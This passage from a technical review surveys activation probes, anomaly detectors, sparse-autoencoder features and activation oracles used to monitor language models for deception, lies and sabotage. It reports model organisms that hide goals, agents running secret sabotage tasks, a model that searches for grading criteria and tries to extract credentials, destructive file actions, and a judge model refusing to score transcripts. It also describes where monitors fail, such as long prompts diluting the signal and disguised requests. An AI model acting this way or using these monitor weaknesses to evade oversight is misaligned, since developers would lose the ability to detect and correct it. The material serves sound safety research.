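A high score on held-out examples from the training dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects the intended property, because those examples share the dataset's accidental patterns. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with perfect accuracy, but each kind came from its own dataset with its own format. When the researchers removed the effect of format, accuracy fell to chance. Probes can perform poorly even on data closely related to their training data. In *Relative Representations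 Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another set, even with the same model.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They call a conversation high-stakes if the model's actions or output could have serious real-world consequences, such as when it gives medical or investment advice. They asked GPT-4o to write pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then messages that people might send in them. The messages, about 8,000 in all, varied in language, length, tone and style. Because GPT-4o had relied too much on particular words when asked for examples directly, the researchers also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. They removed ambiguous examples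 too.

The probes were trained on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and tested on six outside datasets, which included real conversations, medical notes and tool use. Probes that combined activations across tokens using attention, a mean or a similar weighted average worked best. Probes that used only the last token did poorly, which is plausible for a property that depends on the whole conversation. The attention probe's mean AUROC was 0.916, about as good as medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the same task. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse, so the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words.

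At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The researchers had also discarded ambiguous conversations, which made the test easier than real use in that respect. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than the actual stakes, although people who checked the labels largely agreed with them.

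Individual words could still mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". Putting a dangerous request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona lowered the probe's score. Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run improved performance, and with more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model.

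The paper claims that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors, based on the number of arithmetic operations per token. By its estimates, the attention probe needs 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations, while an 8-billion-parameter language model needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. A 70-billion-parameter monitor needs about 8.5 million times as many as the probe.

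These figures leave out the compute used for training and assume that the monitored model has already computed the activations, as it has during a live run. Replaying an old transcript through the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as the 8-billion-parameter monitor needs to read the text. The saving in compute therefore applies to live monitoring or saved activations, not to a one-off search of old text.

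Developers also have to repeat the tests when the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that AUROC misses most of the updates that damage a probe, because the probe can still rank texts correctly while its scores shift relative to the old threshold. Measuring the false positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of these failures. Changes in batch size and numerical precision matter much less. They flipped fewer than one in a thousand verdicts on prompts, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

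### From short to long inputs: the Gemini probes

A study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrates the dilution problem. They trained their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3,175 examples, nearly all short. Some tests hid an attack request at the beginning, at the end or near the end of a very long prompt full of code. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

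A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.13% of these long attacks but only 13.69% of short ones. A probe with attention pooling performed better on short inputs but still missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

Training on long inputs solved most of the problem but took 22 times the computing resources, because the activations no longer fitted into the processors' memory. So the researchers looked for designs that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring heads, each with its own learned weights. It adds up the highest token score from each head, so extra harmless text cannot dilute the signal. The probe they selected computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest average.

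They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at ones similar to MultiMax. The search used some long inputs to score candidates, so long inputs are a less independent test of the probes it found than of the selected probe.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
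|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe (rolling windows) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
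| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The weighted error also covers other test sets, and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. MultiMax missed almost no long attacks but raised many more false alarms on long harmless prompts, as expected when taking a maximum over so many tokens. The window-based probe missed slightly more attacks but avoided most of those false alarms.

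The window-based and AlphaEvolve probes clearly beat the older designs, but the differences among these newer probes were well within the noise. Each probe's result comes from the best of 100 training runs, chosen on separate validation data. On public datasets where the training and test texts were similar, the plain attention probe did as well as any. The newer designs are probably worth using mainly when inputs in deployment will be much longer than those in training.

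The selected probe also missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51%. All the classifiers had trouble with deliberately disguised requests.

Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with a prompted language model in a cascade. The cascade treats requests that the probe scores below a lower threshold as harmless and those above an upper threshold as attacks, and it passes only the rest to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much. The paper gives the share of requests passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

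The evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers chose the best operating points using the test results, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is. The study also covers only users' requests, not the model's replies or actions. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, but their success at recognising dangerous requests is weak evidence that a probe would catch an agent that edits its own tests.

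### What a successful probe does not show

A probe can read information that the model does not use. The property it detects may be correlated with something else that causes the behaviour, or later layers may not use the direction that the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists both possibilities, along with the risk that a sufficiently flexible probe fits noise. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

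Marks and Tegmark tested probes that classify statements as true or false. They shifted the activations of false statements along each probe's direction and measured how far this moved the model towards labelling them true, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model treated false statements like true ones). For probes trained on statements about cities in Llama-2-13B, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. In Llama-2-70B, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. Shifting activations along the directions of two similarly accurate probes can therefore affect a model very differently, but the gap varies between models.

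Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single probe on Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of learned patterns, to obtain 16,384 patterns. They ranked these by how closely each matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer depended on it. Only 12 patterns were in the top 100 of both rankings.

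Removing patterns that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing patterns that mattered mainly to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The patterns that mattered mainly to the probe had a larger effect on the probe's score. Much of the information this probe read therefore had little effect on the model's answers.

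A monitor can still be useful, because it needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour. That link may break when the tasks change or further training changes the model, and accuracy on the old data would not reveal this. If a probe fails, the information may still be present at another layer or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

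## How well probes detect lies, deception and sabotage

Deception is harder to probe for than high-stakes conversations, because people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether it contains deception. In the pricing example, the agent's report that it has fixed the discount is false, but whether it is also a lie or deception depends on what the agent believed and intended. Researchers have built probes for falsehood, belief, intention and role-play, often under similar names, and the choice of target changes the training data.

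### What the label means

| What the label records | Bad example | Matching harmless example | What the probe may learn instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement | "Lyon is in Spain" | "Lyon is in France" | How likely the sentence is |
| A statement the model believes false | The assistant misreports an earlier tool result | It reports the result correctly | Whether the text contradicts itself |
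| An intention to mislead | A statement after an instruction to be deceptive | The same statement after an instruction to be honest | Which instruction the model received |
| A departure from the model's usual view while in a role | A model playing a conspiracy theorist denies the moon landing | The ordinary assistant confirms it | Whether the model is in character |

False statements are easy to collect because researchers can label them using a reference such as an atlas. But models also say false things by mistake, and a probe has little to detect when the model represents the statement as true.

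Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore label only falsehoods that the model knows to be untrue. They train on "contextual" falsehoods, which contradict something stated earlier in the conversation. These labels hold for any competent model, so one dataset can serve many models. Labelling "introspective" falsehoods, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, requires knowledge of the particular model, and the team uses this type only for testing.

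A falsehood label leaves out misleading statements that are true. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 24% of the classified deceptive reports from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were concealment. In one, the agent reported the songs it had added to a playlist but not the removals it had abandoned. A follow-up question can partly help catch these omissions, because the model then has to admit the omission or say something false. Smith and colleagues suggest a falsehood detector, but point out that a falsehood label has many of the same problems as a deception label. For example, it's unclear whether fiction should count as false.

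To label examples for intention to deceive, developers usually keep the statement fixed and change the system prompt, as Bajwa and Poesio did. The label then records whether the model was told to deceive, which may not match whether it intended to.

For role-play, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares each statement with the model's "default belief", which is what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther is lying. They chose it because the user sees the same false content whatever caused it. Smith and colleagues doubt that such a model intends to deceive anyone, since an actor does not expect the audience to believe the lines.

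One of their examples shows how much the choice matters. A user asked Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question, said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Gemma apparently recognised that the letter was wrong, but it was not really trying to fool the user, since it immediately explained what it had done.

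### The FIBS probes

The best results so far come from Hollinsworth and colleagues. Their FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations to which they added a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false answer. They balanced the dataset by label and controlled for length, and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

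The researchers trained four kinds of probe on nine open-weight models and tested them on agents, some of which had instructions to pursue a secret task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and the agent also schedules an unrequested payment of 5,000 for "resort fees". After every tool call, the researchers appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They recorded the probe's score with the answer "No" inserted, then with "Yes", and used the difference. A language model identified the first step that served the secret task. Every step from that point on counted as bad, so the probe had to recognise that sabotage had begun but did not have to find the exact action.

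They compared the probes with judge models, language models that read the transcript and score it for misbehaviour. In the 14 of 26 SHADE-Arena scenarios they used, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 73% of the bad steps at a 1% false positive rate. Qwen flagged 30% when it judged its own transcripts. The probe beat Kimi K3, a large open-weight model used as a judge, by 25 to 28 percentage points in SHADE-Arena and a second environment, BashArena. The best probe also beat both judges on the other two large agents, and it beat the agent's self-report, a measure that compares the probabilities the agent gives to admitting and denying the act.

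Commercial judges were harder to compare because they refused some requests. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of Qwen's bad steps and 5% of the harmless ones. Refusals counted as alarms, so Opus had no usable threshold at a 1% false-positive rate. Refusals were not a problem for GPT-6.1 Sol on the SHADE-Arena runs of Kimi K3, where it was the strongest judge and flagged 65.1% of bad steps. The best probe flagged 64.5% at much lower cost.

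The judges could not read the agent's reasoning or its system prompt. The probes probably had an advantage because the agent computed its activations with the secret instruction in its context. But earlier steps of the same runs count as harmless, which limits how well a probe could do by detecting only that instruction. The researchers also set every detector's threshold on the harmless steps of the test runs, so a developer who had to choose the threshold beforehand might not get the same false positive rate.

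Detection improved with model size, up to a point. With the best probe for each Qwen3.5 model, recall in SHADE-Arena rose from 14% at 2 billion parameters to 46% at 9 billion and 75% at 27 billion, then stayed between 73% and 75% up to 397 billion. Across the three Nemotron-3 models, it rose from 23% to 39% and 46%. Each model produced its own runs, so some of these differences may reflect what the agents did. The probes also improved with more training data. On the three largest models, their AUROC was still rising at the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts.

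No probe design was best on every model. On Kimi K3, a set of linear probes caught 16% of bad steps, while a probe that also uses how activations vary together across tokens caught 65%. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probes caught 46% and the other probe caught 29%.

### Why a high AUROC can hide missed cases

AUROC averages recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, so rates below 2% get only a fiftieth of the weight. A detector that caught nothing at false positive rates below 2% and everything above would have an AUROC of 0.98, but it would be useless to a developer who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of cases.

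The probe for false claims that Zhang and colleagues tested, which had an AUROC of 0.979, comes fairly close to this. It caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs at the 1% setting, 21 at the 2% setting and all 37 at the 5% setting. Many deceptive runs evidently score only slightly below the highest-scoring neutral turns, so a small change in the threshold greatly changes how many runs the probe catches. Because the sample is small, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34% at the 1% setting and from 41% to 71% at the 2% setting.

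Still, if the AUROC refers to whole runs, it implies that at most about 5% of honest runs raised a false alarm at the 2% setting. The honest run scores higher in only 2.1% of all pairs of one honest and one deceptive run. At the 2% setting, the probe misses 16 of the 37 deceptive runs (43.2%), and each of these scores lower than every honest run that raises an alarm. If a share x of honest runs raises an alarm, at least 0.432x of all pairs are therefore in the wrong order, so x can be at most 0.021 / 0.432, or about 5%. The false alarms must then have been concentrated in a few runs, because independent errors on 2% of turns would affect more than a quarter of runs with 16 turns.

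Adding probes for concealment and equivocation made detection worse. The combined detector, which raises an alarm if any of the three probes does, caught 35.9% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and 74.4% at 5%. The test set had only two more deceptive runs than before, so most of the drop must come from the higher thresholds needed to limit false alarms from three probes. All these figures come from replaying Gemini's transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so they are not evidence of what Gemini itself represented as true.

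The BashArena results of Hollinsworth and colleagues show the same weakness of AUROC when it is used to compare detectors. The table covers only steps given to all three detectors to score.

| Agent | Probe: AUROC / recall at 1% | Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge | Agent judging itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 / 73% | 0.976 / 35% | 0.957 / 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 / 66% | 0.967 / 51% | 0.866 / no usable threshold |
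| Kimi K3 | 0.991 / 92% | 0.967 / 48% | 0.978 / 76% |

On Qwen, the probe catches twice as many bad steps as Haiku, although their AUROCs differ by only 0.004. When Nemotron was its own judge, no threshold was usable because it gave the maximum score to slightly more than 1% of harmless steps.

### Role-play and obedience

von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models in character. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and prepared about 100 questions for each. Three models answered every question once in character and once as the ordinary assistant. The researchers kept the questions on which the assistant was right and the persona wrong, which left 8,916 answers.

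On Llama-3.3-70B, most of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was used. When both answers followed the persona prompt, several probes fell below chance.

They suspected that the probes were tracking properties that usually accompany truth, and built three tests that each pair one of these properties with the false answer. In the first, the false answer is the more likely one. In the second, it agrees with a character's private belief, as stated in the system prompt. In the third, it follows a formatting instruction. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between the correct "(13)" and the incorrect "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

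| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood test | Private belief test | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
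| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes did worst on the obedience test. All but one rated "[11]" and similar answers as the more truthful ones, and the exception ranked answers backwards on two other tests.

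The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions for which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, which makes the correct answer disobedient and very unlikely. Both answers appear in the data, labeled for correctness. The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and obedience tests are expected, because the training data were designed to keep it from confusing correctness with likelihood or obedience. Its AUROC on the persona tests was at least 0.900 for all three models, which is more impressive because the training data contain no personas.

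Probes probably also confuse lying with other things that have not been found yet. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. The study also used single questions with one-sentence answers, whereas models may drift into a role over a long conversation.

Some low scores in the table are failures under some definitions of deception but not others. A developer who cares about intention may not want an alarm when a model plays a flat-earther on request. But a probe that rates the true answer as more deceptive than the false one could raise alarms whenever an honest model refuses to play such a role. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar false alarm. The system prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the user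 asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but a standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. In a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that these probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But probes that had learned to detect compliance with a particular instruction would produce much the same result, and the bracket test makes that explanation hard to dismiss.

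They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came from using the probe for lying under pressure on questions where the model had an incentive to deny well-known facts, but 0.697 is still too low for most uses.

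The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose each probe. To check this, they chose a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each type, and the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types. So matching helps, but the types overlap a good deal. Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97.

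Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, varied the kind of lie in the training data. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic regression probe two thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same test set and tested on the other half.

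| Lie in the test set | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human, or a similar false identity | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous procedure | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is further from chance (0.5) than 0.84 is, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the scores would improve the result in the last row but worsen the one in the first, and a developer without labelled examples would not know whether to reverse them.

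At this layer, training on fabrications worked best for the first test set, and training on omissions worked best for the two hazardous ones. For the gender questions, leaving out the extra data worked best. A mixture of all three kinds was never best at either of the two layers tested. This seems to be evidence against the idea that more varied data will solve the problem, but the mixture was no larger than the other training sets, so it presumably had only about a third as many examples of each kind. Moustafa and colleagues also ran no significance tests.

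### Better data, or no single signal?

These results could mean that probes have failed because of narrow training data and small models, and that both problems are disappearing. They could also mean that models have no single internal signal for deception, so any probe will miss the kinds of deception its training data did not cover.

The near-perfect results from probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie show that activations usually contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers. They do not show whether different kinds of lies share a signal or each have their own. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a similar result. Truth probes trained only on contexts in which the model complied scored near zero on deceptive contexts, whereas probes trained on both kinds of context reached an AUROC of 1.000. The activations in deceptive contexts still contained the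 information, but the narrowly trained probes' predictions were reversed. Testing a single probe on kinds of deception absent from its training data gives better evidence of whether the signal is shared.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using system prompts that led the models to lie. All four detectors did better on more capable models. They also trained 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately made to misbehave in a known way. Each had a hidden habit, such as inventing citations, that it acknowledged in its chain of thought but denied in its answers.

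On these models, a probe based on honest and deceptive instructions fell from 0.85 to 0.52 in balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged), where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both the kind of lie and the training contributed to these drops. When a system prompt gave the original models a similar secret about the user's gender, the instruction probe was again near chance, but the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in an influential earlier result for the instruction probe. Correcting it lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

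The best evidence for the first reading comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who tested their FIBS probes on seven of these model organisms and one of their own. Although trained only on contextual falsehoods, the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately failed at mathematics. The two activation probes of Cooney and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.75, but the comparison is not exact because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers on which a chain-of-thought monitor agreed with their label. The model's self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908. On hidden goals, the large dataset may therefore have added little to what the model's answer probabilities already revealed.

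The researchers built a model organism that steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials of this goal with business customers, at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials with free users. The researchers suggest that the persona facing free users may not believe it has the goal. If so, even a probe that detects lies well could miss a hidden goal when a developer questions the model in the wrong context.

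Most of the evidence for a shared signal comes from lies that the experimenters prompted. *Rift* (2026) describes a linear probe built on Qwen that also detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The signal also carried over between languages, even after the researchers made the honest prompts as long as the deceptive ones. These results suggest that at least some kinds of lie share a signal, although one direction in the activations probably doesn't cover them all, given the reversed scores in the tests by Moustafa and colleagues.

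Several overlapping signals would explain both results. They would also explain why the more complex FIBS probes did so much better than linear ones on Kimi K3, though not why those probes did worse on Nemotron-3 Ultra. If there are several signals, better data can still produce one detector that covers many kinds of deception, even though no single signal is common to them all. A developer would still have to test the detector on each kind separately, because a good average can hide a kind that it misses, or one where it rates honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

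Model size seems to matter less than the probe's training data. A probe trained on better-chosen examples passed the persona tests on the same 70-billion-parameter model where the earlier probes had failed them. Neither improvement has yet been tested on the case that most worries Smith and colleagues, a model that deceives strategically without being told or trained to, because nobody has reliably labeled examples of this.

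## Looking inside the model without labelled examples

Developers cannot train a probe for behaviour that nobody has foreseen or labelled. They can instead look for activations unlike those in a set of trusted runs, split activations into features and see which ones are active, or train a language model to describe activations in words. These methods mostly postpone the labelling, because someone still has to decide whether an outlier, a feature or a description is a sign of misbehaviour.

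### Flagging unusual activations

Mechanistic anomaly detection begins with runs that people have checked and trust. The developer records activations from these runs, fits a probability distribution to them, and scores each new activation by its distance from that distribution. A common choice is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score is then the Mahalanobis distance

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

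As in the corrected probe direction, Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and in trusted runs each had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula becomes

d² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36.

A new activation of (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, while (2, −2) has a distance of 6.3. Both are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but (2, −2) breaks the pattern that the two coordinates normally rise and fall together. If the trusted activations follow a Gaussian, only 1% of them have a distance above 3.03, so a threshold at that value flags (2, −2) but not (2, 2).

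*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains that under a Gaussian, a larger distance always means a lower probability. The paper used Gaussian scores to find linguistic anomalies. These scores don't measure harm, since a sentence can be an outlier merely because it is odd.

With 8,192 numbers per activation, the covariance matrix Σ has about 34 million distinct entries, and a developer needs more than 8,192 trusted activations just to invert it. Researchers therefore often shrink the input first. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to make systematic errors when the prompt mentioned "Bob" but not when it mentioned "Alice". The researchers ran a probe at every layer and kept only its outputs, which reduced each example to a short list of numbers. They fitted the Gaussian to these numbers for Alice's easy questions, then tested whether the distance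 separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Testing on harder questions is more realistic because people may be able to vouch only for answers to easy ones.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many more scores. One was the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Another counted internal features that had never been active on trusted data. No detector worked across all models and tasks. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to catch unforeseen behaviour, because the developer has no examples of that behaviour to help choose the right detector.

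In the pricing example, a detector fitted to trusted repairs might flag an honest repair because the program is in an unfamiliar language. It might miss the edited test if the trusted runs contain similar edits that nobody noticed. The weights also change during training, so harmless activations can drift from a distribution fitted to an earlier checkpoint. The developer then has to refit the detector on new runs, and someone has to confirm that those runs can be trusted.

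A person therefore has to find out what made each outlier unusual. One check is to replace the unusual part of the activation with a typical value and let the model continue. In the toy case, that could mean changing (2, −2) to (2, 1.6), since 1.6 is the average second number when the first is 2. If the agent then edits the test much less often over many runs, the anomaly probably had something to do with the edit.

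### Splitting activations into features

A distance gives no hint of what is unusual. The patterns that a sparse autoencoder learns, which researchers call features, can help with this. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind them: models represent concepts roughly as directions, and they squeeze in more concepts than they have dimensions. The autoencoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as

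ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while limiting how many strengths can differ from zero.

The features come without names, so a person or a language model has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. The dictionary of features can also have gaps that are hard to predict, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

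Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes using such features to monitor reinforcement learning. The method was only partly free of labels, because Anthropic began with a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception and distress, and used contrasting pairs of texts to find matching features. It then added features that had stood out in earlier investigations.

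Anthropic regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. This rule flags many ordinary transcripts when there are many features. With 50 independent features, for example, about 40% would exceed at least one threshold. Claude clustered the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying clusters.

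In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this workaround. The solution was valid, and a reviewer could reasonably call it harmless, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones. The card's examples are good evidence that the features can find real problems, but it gives no detection rate, so how many they miss is unknown.

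### Checking what a feature does

Researchers can test a feature by steering, which means adding its direction to the activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model runs. Anthropic used steering on a session in which Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from another program's memory. An "unsafe and risky code" feature was active during the attempt.

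Subtracting the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the search for credentials, but because the model refused more often. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. Its activation is therefore not a simple measure of bad intent.

Steering can also reveal influences that few people would think to label. Anthropic cut transcripts off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue them many times. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless continuations of similar transcripts.

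### Comparing checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two or more models, such as two checkpoints from the same training run. It reads both checkpoints' activations on the same token and produces a single list of strengths, but rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with separate directions. The relative length of a feature's two directions shows where the feature matters:

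R = ‖d_early‖ / (‖d_early‖ + ‖d_late‖).

An R near 0.5 indicates a feature shared by both checkpoints, an R near 1 a feature of the early checkpoint, and an R near 0 a feature of the late one. If the length is 0.2 for the early checkpoint and 1.8 for the late one, R is 0.1. Such a feature would be worth examining if it was most active when the agent edited tests.

Some ways of enforcing sparsity make shared features look as if they belong to only one model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids this by keeping only the strongest features in each batch of tokens. Training, on the other hand, favours shared features over exclusive ones, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models at once. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) counters this bias by dividing up the dictionary in advance. Without such a correction, the comparison could easily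 miss a feature that is new in the late checkpoint.

A new feature may also have no effect on behaviour. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows features through the early training of language models, therefore estimates how setting each feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct answer.

Anthropic had less success explaining why some misbehaviour increased during the later training of Mythos Preview. The causal effects of individual features often changed during this training, and the researchers found no clear link between a feature's effect and the change in its activity. In some cases they made more progress by searching the training data for key phrases and commands.

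### Describing activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is usually a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a version whose prompt contains the activations from layer 18, one per token, and a question in plain English.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that oracles trained on varied tasks also work on unfamiliar ones, and match or beat earlier interpretability methods at auditing models. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Fine-tuning can also give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts,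 so its failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do without known answers. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns one activation into a short text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for texts that make the reconstruction more accurate. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained,

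FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

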